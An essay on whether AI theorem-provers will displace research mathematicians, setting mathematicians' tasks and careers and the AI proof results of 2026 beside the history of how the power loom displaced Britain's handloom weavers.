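# Will Machines Displace Research Mathematicians as They Displaced Earlier Skilled Trades?

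## What does a research mathematician's job consist of?

Universities, research institutes and occasionally companies pay research mathematicians to discover new mathematics and prove that it is true. Most research mathematicians also teach. They usually present their work in papers, which state new results with their proofs and which journals publish after other specialists have read them. Machines have long helped with calculation, but until recently only people could do most of the proving. In 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, and many mathematicians now ask whether machines will displace them as they displaced handloom weavers and the clerks who did sums by hand before electronic computers. The answer depends a good deal on what the job includes, since machines take over parts of a job before they take over the whole.

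### A small theorem

Adding the odd numbers in order gives 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. These totals are all squares, so we might guess that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². A claim that somebody believes but nobody has yet proved is called a *conjecture*. Testing it on a million cases would make it more plausible but wouldn't prove it, because infinitely many cases would remain.

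A *proof* settles the conjecture for every case at once. It is an argument in which each step follows from earlier steps or from known facts. The proof here is short. Suppose the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 equals (*n* + 1)². So if the pattern holds at one stage, it holds at the next, and since it holds at the start (1 = 1²), it holds at every stage. Once proved, the conjecture is called a *theorem*, or a *lemma* if it serves only as a step towards a larger theorem.

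Proofs in journals look much like that one, prose mixed with symbols, for readers who can fill the gaps. How much detail a proof needs depends on its audience, as the mathematician Schwer (2025), in *The meaning of doing mathematics*, points out, and the standard for a valid proof has shifted over the centuries. A *formal proof* leaves no gaps: its author writes it in a language in which a computer can check every step. The most used program and language for this is Lean. In Lean, with its standard library of mathematics loaded, the theorem about odd numbers looks like this:

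```
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The first line states that for every natural number *n*, the numbers 2*i* + 1, with *i* running from 0 to *n* − 1, add up to *n*². The rest is the argument above. The `zero` line proves the starting case, and the `succ` line proves the step from *n* to *n* + 1, where `ih` is the assumption that the claim holds for *n* and `ring` does the algebra. Lean rejects the file if any step fails, but it cannot check whether the first line is what the author meant to claim or whether the result matters.

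### From question to published theorem

Work on a new result usually involves eleven tasks: choosing the problem, reading the literature, trying examples, calculating, conjecturing, defining, searching for a proof, checking, writing, refereeing and explaining. The order is loose, and mathematicians move back and forth between them.

*The Social Proof*, a blog post from December 2025, describes how mathematicians spend their working days. It draws on a year of interviews with thirty of them, from doctoral students to emeritus professors and from probability theory to algebraic geometry. The interviewer asked how they had begun work on their latest problem, which lemma they had last had to look up, and when they had last thought a task too tedious for a human, as well as about collaboration, keeping notes and abandoned ideas, and AI. The post's central claim is that proving takes up only a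 small part of their time, and that searching, translating, testing and talking take up most of it. This is an impression rather than a measurement, because the study was informal. The interviewer registered no plan beforehand and gives no count of who answered what, and the interviewees named in the post work mostly at French institutions. But the accounts are concrete, and they fit what mathematicians write about themselves elsewhere.

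Mathematicians often find problems by talking to each other. Interviewees traced their ideas to a seminar remark, an odd piece of notation or a corridor conversation. Julien Sabin, a junior professor at Rennes, said that two people at a blackboard get much further than one. Olivier Dudas, of the mathematics institute in Marseille, described ideas that stay in the mind for weeks or months before their point becomes clear.

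Then somebody has to find out whether the answer is already known. This takes a minute for the odd numbers, whose pattern Greek mathematicians knew more than two thousand years ago, and the project would end there. In research it can be the hardest part, because the same idea turns up in different fields under different names. Sabin described a Japanese mathematician's paper, close to his own work, which cited a Russian proof from the 1980s so abstract that he could hardly see the connection. Dudas had joined a laboratory whose subject was far from his training, and was trying with a postdoctoral colleague to extend a result about one family of groups. When that failed, the colleague suggested another tool, the theta correspondence, but keyword searches found nothing because the papers on it used different notation. Dudas had to translate them into his own mathematical language and rebuild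 the argument himself. They would never have found one paper they came to rely on without knowing beforehand what to look for. Samuel Le Fourn, a number theorist in Grenoble, described a constant fear of repeating what someone proved decades ago.

Two early-career mathematicians described the job similarly in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study of which tasks AI might take over across American jobs. One said that papers in the field can run to hundreds of pages and that studying them takes up most of the day. This person saw seminars mainly as a place to find collaborators.

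The sums of odd numbers illustrate trying examples, calculating and conjecturing, though in research the examples may need days of programming in specialised algebra software. Schwer compares this stage to an expedition in which each person carries a partly drawn map of the terrain and no two maps agree. Defining is less visible to outsiders. Describing odd numbers as those that two does not divide gives the proof above nothing to calculate with, but writing them as 2*i* + 1 makes it a line of algebra. On a larger scale, a good definition can turn a hopeless problem into a routine one. This is much of what people mean when they call mathematicians theory builders as well as problem solvers, as *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) does.

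*Proof search* means finding an argument that establishes a stated claim. It usually involves breaking the claim into lemmas, some of which contain the main idea of the proof while others are technical. By 2025 many of the interviewees were handing small technical lemmas to AI systems, along with typesetting, diagrams and simulation code. They complained that the systems invented references, and that every small correction produced a new text they had to check from the beginning.

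The author checks the proof and, with luck, a few friends do too. Writing it up takes much longer than an outsider might expect. Authors try to make the argument look easy, and Schwer recalls with approval a referee who remarked that a theorem now looked "almost natural". They also leave out the explorations that led nowhere, although Schwer observes that later work may grow out of them. The journal's editor then sends the paper to one or more specialist referees, who judge, normally without pay, whether it is correct and whether it matters. Refereeing was already under pressure in 2025. Paul Bourgade, an editor of the *Annals of Probability*, reported a steady rise in submissions by AI, all of them trivial or wild, and expected that one day they would be neither. Thomas Leblé, a researcher in Paris, thought it senseless to help people write more papers without helping them read more.

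Mathematicians go on explaining a result for years afterwards, in lectures, surveys, textbooks and classrooms. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Williamson (2026) uses the old image of mathematics as a long conversation and speaks fondly of the slow digestion of its main points. Schwer goes further, arguing that a proof is of little use to the community until its author can pass on the understanding behind it. Not every mathematician would put it so strongly, but many would agree with Thomas Bitoun, a professor in Shanghai, who said in an interview that what a computer tells him does not convince him until it also makes sense to him.

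The interviewer therefore concluded that AI would reduce the friction in mathematicians' work and leave discovery to them. The two mathematicians in *Future of Work with AI Agents* called it useless for their work. Events in 2026 have made both judgements outdated, though the descriptions of what mathematicians do remain more accurate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, cites a December 2025 interview as a sign of how quickly practice can change, because the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said then that he found AI useful mainly for writing and transcription.

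### Careers and credit

Aspiring research mathematicians first earn a doctorate, for which they must prove something new under a supervisor's guidance. In the United States the median new doctoral graduate in mathematics is 29 and has spent 5.8 years on the programme, according to *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, statistical profiles* from NCSES, the federal statistical centre for science and engineering. After the doctorate, they take one or more postdoctoral posts, which are temporary research jobs of a few years each. A minority then win a tenure-track post, a probationary professorship that leads to a permanent appointment, called tenure, if senior colleagues approve. Career paths differ in other countries, but most also have temporary posts before the permanent one. *A Discrete–Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* (2026) describes how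 numbers shrink along the American path, as only some doctoral graduates seek academic careers and fewer still obtain permanent posts.

American universities awarded 2,004 doctorates in mathematics and statistics in the academic year 2024, down 3 per cent, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. The American Mathematical Society, which surveys departments, counted 1,960 for 2017–18, so the yearly number seems to have stayed near two thousand for some time. What new doctorate holders do next varies a great deal between branches, according to the 2024 figures in NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*. The percentages in the first three rows are shares of those who reported their plans.

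| Doctors of 2024 | Mathematics | Applied mathematics | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to a postdoctoral post | 40.7% | 34.1% | 23.3% |
| Going to other employment | 27.4% | 38.4% | 53.1% |
| Still looking for work or study | 29.6% | 26.1% | 22.3% |
| Share of other employment in academe | 61.7% | 34.4% | 29.3% |
| Share of other employment in industry or business | 27.5% | 56.4% | 57.1% |

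Many statisticians leave for industry, while those with doctorates in mathematics proper mostly stay near universities. AI provers affect this second group's careers most directly. Of the 811 mathematics doctors who reported their plans, the percentages imply that only about 43 had a tenure-track job waiting. Among those taking jobs other than postdoctoral posts, 57 per cent expected mainly to teach and 25 per cent mainly to do research. Prospects had worsened since two years earlier, when NCSES found 47.5 per cent of new mathematics doctors going to postdoctoral posts and 23.1 per cent still looking. AI can hardly explain that change, since the academic year 2024 ended before AI systems could do much research-level proving.

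Mathematicians advance mainly by proving hard theorems first. The first to publish a proof gets the credit, and often a place in the theorem's name, while whoever comes second with the same result may have nothing to publish. Schwer concedes that the profession encourages outsiders to see a mathematician's contribution as a list of true statements, because it hires people and awards grants on that basis. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, argues that the people who complete the last step of a famous problem also get to decide which problems are important. Proof search is one of a mathematician's eleven tasks, but committees also use it as a test to select people whom they then expect to choose problems, referee, teach and explain. A machine that proves theorems could spoil that test even if it did none of the other ten tasks.

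### Tasks and jobs

Economists who study automation divide a job into *tasks*, which are separable pieces such as checking a lemma or teaching a calculus class. A task's *exposure* is how far machines can do it at acceptable quality and lower cost. Long numerical calculations have been almost completely exposed for decades, but persuading a sceptical seminar that a question deserves attention is much less exposed. *Displacement* is the loss of paid work by people when a machine does their tasks more cheaply. It happens when a department hires one postdoctoral researcher instead of two because software now proves the lemmas. A professor who uses the same software to finish a paper sooner is not displaced. A *complement* is a task or worker that becomes more valuable when a machine does the neighbouring tasks. If software produces thousands of proofs, a person who can tell which few are worth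 reading is a complement. A *bottleneck* is the slowest remaining task, which limits output once the others are automated, and refereeing is an obvious candidate.

A job can survive the loss of many of its tasks because the remaining ones still take a person's time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper takes 1,000 hours, 400 of them spent searching for a proof. If a machine takes over the search, the paper still takes a mathematician 600 hours, so five papers take as long as three used to. If universities and funders want five, there is as much work as before. If they still want only three, two fifths of the hours disappear. The example doesn't show whether anyone would pay for the extra papers. The more of the work the machine does, the more demand must grow to keep the same number of people busy. If it takes over 900 of the 1,000 hours, demand must grow tenfold, and if it takes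 over all 1,000, no increase in demand can keep mathematicians employed.

Few mathematicians, however, are paid only to write papers. A professor's salary also covers lecturing, examining and supervising students, and those duties do not shrink when theorems become easier to produce. Some of these duties are hard to automate because of their purpose. As *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) puts it, producing correct homework does not achieve the aim of training a mathematician. A postdoc's job is much closer to pure research, so a postdoc has less other work to fall back on.

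## How much of research mathematics can machines now do?

Postdocs win their next job mainly by finding proofs, the task at which AI systems improved most visibly in 2026. In 2025, models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026, some leading mathematicians set First Proof, ten research problems whose answers they already had. OpenAI (2026) judged that its model had probably solved at least five, and added that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the ten in a week. By the end of November, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

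### Generate and check

The systems behind these results are language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Recent ones write out long stretches of working before they answer, so they can try an idea and start again if it fails. Companies charge for the output by the *token*, a unit a little shorter than a word. An *agent* is a model that works by itself for minutes or days, with tools for tasks such as searching or running code.

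Somebody first has to choose a problem and state it. An open conjecture may be false, so it makes sense to ask some agents for a proof and others for a disproof. Most of the arguments they propose fail, but running many attempts in parallel makes up for this. If, hypothetically, each attempt at a lemma had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that 3,000 attempts would all fail would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, leaving about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

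Finding the three or so good arguments among the 3,000 is then difficult, since many of the bad ones will look convincing. If the answer is a *counterexample*, a single case that breaks the conjecture, a computer can often check it by direct calculation. An expert may take weeks to check a general proof. The alternative is to translate the proof into Lean, which models can now often do themselves. Lean accepts the proof or shows which step fails. The models use these failures in their next attempts, and the cycle continues until a proof passes or the funding stops. People still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem.

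The person directing the AI may contribute very little. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's report on mathematicians and AI (August 2026), the start-up founder Dmitry Rybin asked ChatGPT in July to "do a breakthrough" on a hypothesis about flows in networks, and prodded it to keep going each time it failed. It eventually produced a counterexample, which Rybin checked himself.

### From May to July

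Many mathematicians date the first major AI discovery to May. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives slightly more, with *n* raised to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant. Because log log *n* grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent falls towards 1. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

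An unreleased OpenAI model proved Erdős wrong. It showed that for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, so the exponent does not approach 1 as *n* grows. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems from algebraic number theory. Specialists knew these systems well but were surprised that they were relevant to points in the plane. According to OpenAI's announcement (2026), the model was general-purpose, and the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

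People chose the collection, checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Smithsonian Magazine reported that OpenAI withheld the model's original output and published a proof that mathematicians had rewritten, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much they improved the argument. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who helped with the rewriting, told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the literature contained very similar ideas that the model had not credited. The result also gave mathematicians new work. Sawin, Thomas Bloom and colleagues soon used similar techniques to disprove another of Erdős's conjectures, on sums and products of numbers.

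In July people got comparable results from models that anyone could pay to use. On 10 July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which was about fifty years old. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected if any one link breaks, one can choose closed loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. The prompt called for at least eight hours of work, but the model returned a proof after one hour (Alberto 2026). The Jacobian counterexample followed ten days later. Howlett (2026) judges in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that any one of these results could have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job a few months earlier.

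### The Jacobian counterexample

Some rules turn three numbers into three others by polynomial formulas, which use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The *Jacobian* of such a rule, calculated from the formulas' derivatives, measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks the space around each point. Where the Jacobian isn't zero, anyone who knows the result and roughly where the starting point was can recover that point exactly. The Jacobian conjecture was that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, the result alone is enough to recover the starting point, because no two starting points give the same result. This is easy to see with one variable, because a polynomial whose derivative is a non-zero constant, such as 3*x* + 5, has a straight-line graph and never takes the same value twice.

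The counterexample that Anthropic's model Claude Fable found turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

```
first:   (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
second:  y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
third:   2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

Checking the counterexample takes two steps. The first is to compute the Jacobian, which is tedious by hand and instant with algebra software. Everything cancels except −2, so the rule satisfies the conjecture's condition. The second is to find two starting points with the same result. The point (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. The first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second gives −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The result is again (−1/4, 0, 0), as it is for (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions, and in every higher dimension,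 since one can add variables and leave them unchanged. It remains open in two dimensions.

Finding the formulas was harder, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The formulas in the example have degree up to seven. A general formula of that degree in three variables has 120 coefficients, so three formulas have 360. Their Jacobian can have degree 18, which means that those 360 coefficients must be chosen to make about 1,300 unwanted terms cancel. Even if each coefficient could only be a whole number from −12 to 12, the range of the actual ones, there would be 25³⁶⁰ candidates, a number with more than 500 digits and far too many to try.

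Mathematicians have since worked out why such an example can exist. The cubic polynomial (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, because any of the three roots can go into the linear factor. Someone who sees only the cubic can't tell which pair of factors was multiplied. But if they know that the linear factor was close to *t* − 1, and the cubic then changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, and the right linear factor is the one whose root is still near 1. So the multiplication can be undone locally but not from the cubic alone, as a counterexample requires. The pairs of factors must then be restricted to a three-dimensional slice that polynomial formulas can turn into ordinary three-dimensional space. This works for a certain choice of slice, though Tao admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

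Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the map on 20 July. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited a colleague, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. The paper also confirms the example in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, and others confirmed it in Lean on the same day.

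### From ten results to hundreds

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. None of the problems had seen progress on its main question for at least a decade. The results included limits on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space, and the first *non-sofic group*, an infinite algebraic structure that no finite one approximates. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then formalised each one in Lean. The company took responsibility for the proofs but declined to claim human authorship.

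One of the ten concerned games for two players who share quantum particles but can't communicate. The proof shows that if the players can't always win a single game, their chance of winning many copies at once falls exponentially with the number of copies. Henry Yuen had proved a slower rate of decline in 2016 and had always meant to return to the problem. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the new proof starts where his paper stopped, and that GPT-5.5 had made little progress when he tried it on the problem a month earlier.

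The September result took much more effort. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and since the 1930s mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 1 September OpenAI's staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of these problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what followed in unusual detail.

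Staff divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, and gave some groups the versions of the problem that asked for a proof and others those that asked for a disproof. They also set easier problems, and in about 50 hours nearly a hundred agents solved one of them, a similar question about fluids without friction. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the new solution as a starting point, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. From time to time they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest. A group of about 10,000 agents found the answer on 5 September, 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra formalised it in Lean in another 17 hours. The answer is a spiralling vortex that starts from a fluid at rest, under a smooth force, and reaches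 unlimited speed while its energy stays finite.

The strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, who had built flows that break down by stacking infinitely many well-behaved layers. The prize problem requires a smooth force, which their layers did not produce, and the AI supplied the missing step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that a rival team relied on the same work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had used several companies' models to solve related problems, and announced their results twelve hours before OpenAI. OpenAI said it had not seen their work but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of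 whether researchers can safely share unpublished discoveries with these companies' tools.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given the model. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the release in its first days. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases, and 42 per cent came with a complete proof in Lean. By 10 October the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the proofs without a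 Lean version could have problems. Some results also depend on others in the release. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions rests on two of the other new papers.

The most important result in that collection was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which was fully proved only in November. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on the centre line of a strip. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a sliver at the strip's edge, and this step ruled them out in a quarter of the strip's width. Its Lean statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function, so a reader can easily check that it means what it should.

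OpenAI's next announcement, on 26 October, included a proof of the 1991 local smoothing conjecture about waves. A wave can focus very sharply at one instant, but the conjecture states that the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and the model proved it in every dimension. Yang Liang (2026) reported on the Chinese news site DoNews that the key step was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The model found the proof on 18 October, and it was formalized in Lean a day later. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction, which mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only in 2025.

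In November other groups produced similar results with the companies' models. The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that on most random inputs, quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. Its system ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider, a trade publication. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that specialists had since read and understood it. Later that month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the set of links with the smallest total length that connects a network. It takes time proportional to the network's size and makes no random choices. Computer scientists had sought such a method for decades. The three credited the main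 ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

### What the results cost

Published figures for the cost of computing vary widely. OpenAI calculated that the tokens for all ten August results would cost roughly $2,000 at the rates for Sol, a model already on sale, or about $200 a result. Alberto compares the total to one doctoral student's monthly stipend. For the October release, Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 a result, based on an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing for Navier–Stokes cost several million dollars. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in that work.

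The lower figures cover only the successful attempts. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged in August that the company had also tried other major problems and failed. In October the model was given nearly eleven problems for every result it produced. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost roughly $1,000 to $11,000. That is still small compared with the salary of someone who works on such a problem for years, though it omits the cost of training the model and the time people spend checking and explaining the proofs.

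### Limits that experts reported

In August the security technologist Bruce Schneier and a co-author argued in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) that AI models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. They divided the results so far into two kinds. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture. Others applied known techniques where no expert had thought to use them. They put the unit distance result in the second group, because a specialist in algebraic number theory who had deliberately looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. They had not seen a model build a substantial new theory to solve a problem, but they expected this to change and guessed it would happen sooner rather than later.

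Later results have overtaken much of this. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, and most of the others settled general statements. The comparison with experienced mathematicians in proof search no longer holds either, since they had worked on Navier–Stokes and local smoothing for decades without solving them. Brown's August remark that machines had not yet solved any Millennium Prize Problems, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, was out of date within six weeks.

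The point about new theories has held up better. The Navier–Stokes proof relied on a human strategy, and the October paper on the Riemann zeros presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also develops a new tool. The auxiliary equation behind local smoothing is new, but it doesn't amount to a theory. Most mathematicians also extend and combine existing theories rather than found new ones, though, so this limit protects fewer of them than it might seem to. Brown also observed in August that Astra was not posing interesting new conjectures. The October release could hardly test that, because OpenAI supplied the problems.

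Two further limits concern what happens after a proof exists. In August, Wood told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the best models over-explain the easy parts and hurry through the hard ones. Buckmaster had the same trouble that month, and called the first AI-written proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read". OpenAI's practice in October suggests that the problem persisted. The company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of the new manuscripts, which *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes as a kind of raw research data.

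Andreas Thom, whose papers with Gábor Kun had prepared the way for the non-sofic group, granted in August that AI solved problems very cleverly. But he thought the concepts had emerged only when people engaged with the proof, as he and Kun did in quickly publishing a simpler version that built on it. By autumn people and models were sharing that work too. One October paper showed that Landau–Siegel zeros, which would have disturbed the expected pattern of the primes, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians posted a series of simpler proofs within weeks. Ben Green of Oxford reached an especially elegant one in conversation with Astra and claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, used AI to shorten the argument to three pages. Bryce Kerr in Canberra, who wrote another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly.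 He asks a model for the main idea, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck.

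## How did the power loom displace the handloom weavers?

To make cotton cloth, spinners twist raw cotton into yarn and weavers interlace the yarn on a loom. In Britain machines took over most spinning in the last decades of the eighteenth century, and most weaving between about 1815 and 1845. In between, people who wove by hand had more work and better pay than ever before. Their pay then fell, and later their work disappeared. Mathematicians who now make sense of machine-made proofs may be in a similar period, so it matters what caused the weavers' good years and what ended them.

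### Cheap yarn

Women used to spin yarn by hand in their cottages. In the early 1700s it took over 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). That fell to 2,000 hours after Samuel Crompton introduced his spinning machine, the mule, in about 1780, and to 300 by about 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, and weaving became the bottleneck because no machine could yet do it. Cotton goods grew from 6 per cent of British exports by value in the mid-1780s to 42 per cent thirty years later.

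Weavers mostly worked at home. Merchants, known as manufacturers, brought them yarn, collected the cloth and paid by the piece. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen 2017) estimates that Britain had 37,000 handloom weavers of cotton in 1780, 95,000 in 1792 and 184,000 in 1806. The early figures are rough because Allen derives them from the quantity of yarn. Pay rose too. Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. Between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average about a third more than the labourer, which was 93 per cent more than the earlier ratio would have given them. Allen calls this 93 per cent a *rent*, a return on a skill that was temporarily scarce.

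Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, so many former spinners moved into it. But in farming districts many women lost their earnings from spinning and found nothing to replace them. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but not afterwards, and some economists concluded that machinery would always be painless for workers. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book to say he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the handloom weavers were the likely reason.

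### A slow machine that paid

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, patented a power loom in the 1780s. He spent about £30,000 on improving it and never made a profit from it. William Horrocks of Stockport succeeded soon after 1800, though his machine wove more slowly than a person.

Historians measure a loom's speed in *picks* per minute, where a pick is one pass of the shuttle carrying a thread across the cloth. A standard piece of printer's cloth was 29 yards long with 84 crosswise threads to the inch, so it needed 29 × 36 × 84 = 87,696 picks. A good handloom weaver made 100 picks a minute while the loom was running, but stopping to set up and mend broken threads lowered the average to about 65. At that rate a piece took 22½ hours, and a weaver finished about two a week. The speeds below are Allen's, and the hours are the number of picks divided by those speeds.

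| Loom | Average picks per minute | Hours per piece on one loom |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom, good weaver | 65 | 22.5 |
| Horrocks's power loom, 1802 | 35 | 41.8 |
| Improved versions, by about 1820 | 65 | 22.5 |
| Roberts's loom, 1822 | 76 | 19.2 |
| Power looms of 1836 | 100 | 14.6 |
| Kenworthy and Bullough's loom, 1842 | 130 | 11.2 |
| Power looms of 1860 | 200 | 7.3 |

Horrocks's loom could compete partly because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women, who earned less than handloom weavers. The dressing machine, patented in 1803 and 1804, also helped by stiffening the lengthwise threads with flour paste before they went onto the loom. This task had taken up much of the weaver's time, so one weaver with an assistant could now run two looms.

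The other reason was that handloom weavers had become expensive. Allen calculated what a piece of printer's cloth would have cost in a mill of 100 power looms running at various speeds, at 1800 to 1817 prices. Handwoven cloth sold for about 300 pence a piece. A mill with a dressing machine could match that price at 33 picks a minute, just below the 35 that Horrocks achieved. Allen then repeated the calculation as if the weavers had never had their good years and still earned 70 per cent of a labourer's wage. Handwoven cloth would then have cost 245 pence, and a power loom would have needed about 70 picks a minute to match it, a speed looms did not reach until around 1820. On this account, the weavers' high pay made a poor machine profitable, and owners improved it while it was earning money.

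The match between 33 and 35 is probably partly luck, since the model rests on dozens of estimated costs. But a comparison with Ireland supports the argument. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, yet in the 1840s, after they had ruined Britain's cotton weavers, manufacturers in Ulster still had linen woven by hand because wages there were so low. After the Famine reduced the population, wages rose, and in the 1850s the manufacturers began to install power looms. Allen also suggests that without the golden age nobody might ever have invented the power loom, but his evidence for that is much weaker than his evidence for a delay.

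Power looms took over coarse calico first, then medium grades such as printer's cloth, then finer weaves. According to an older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, the power loom suited some materials and qualities better than others. It also saved little on the cheapest goods, whose weavers earned next to nothing.

| Year | Share of cloth woven by power | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
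| 1806 | 0% | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 108,894 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

The power loom gained its advantage more gradually than some accounts suggest. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historian David Landes, who wrote that by the mid-1820s a boy with two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver. At the speeds Allen gives, two power looms running at 76 picks a minute for a 69-hour factory week would produce about three and a half times as much as a good handloom weaver working 47½ hours, though even that advantage was enough to ruin the weavers.

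### Falling pay, steady numbers

Weavers' pay fell long before their numbers did. According to figures that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910 and that Acemoglu and Johnson use, a handloom weaver earned 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Between 1806 and 1820 the number of weavers rose by almost a third, so the trade would have seemed to be doing well if judged only by employment.

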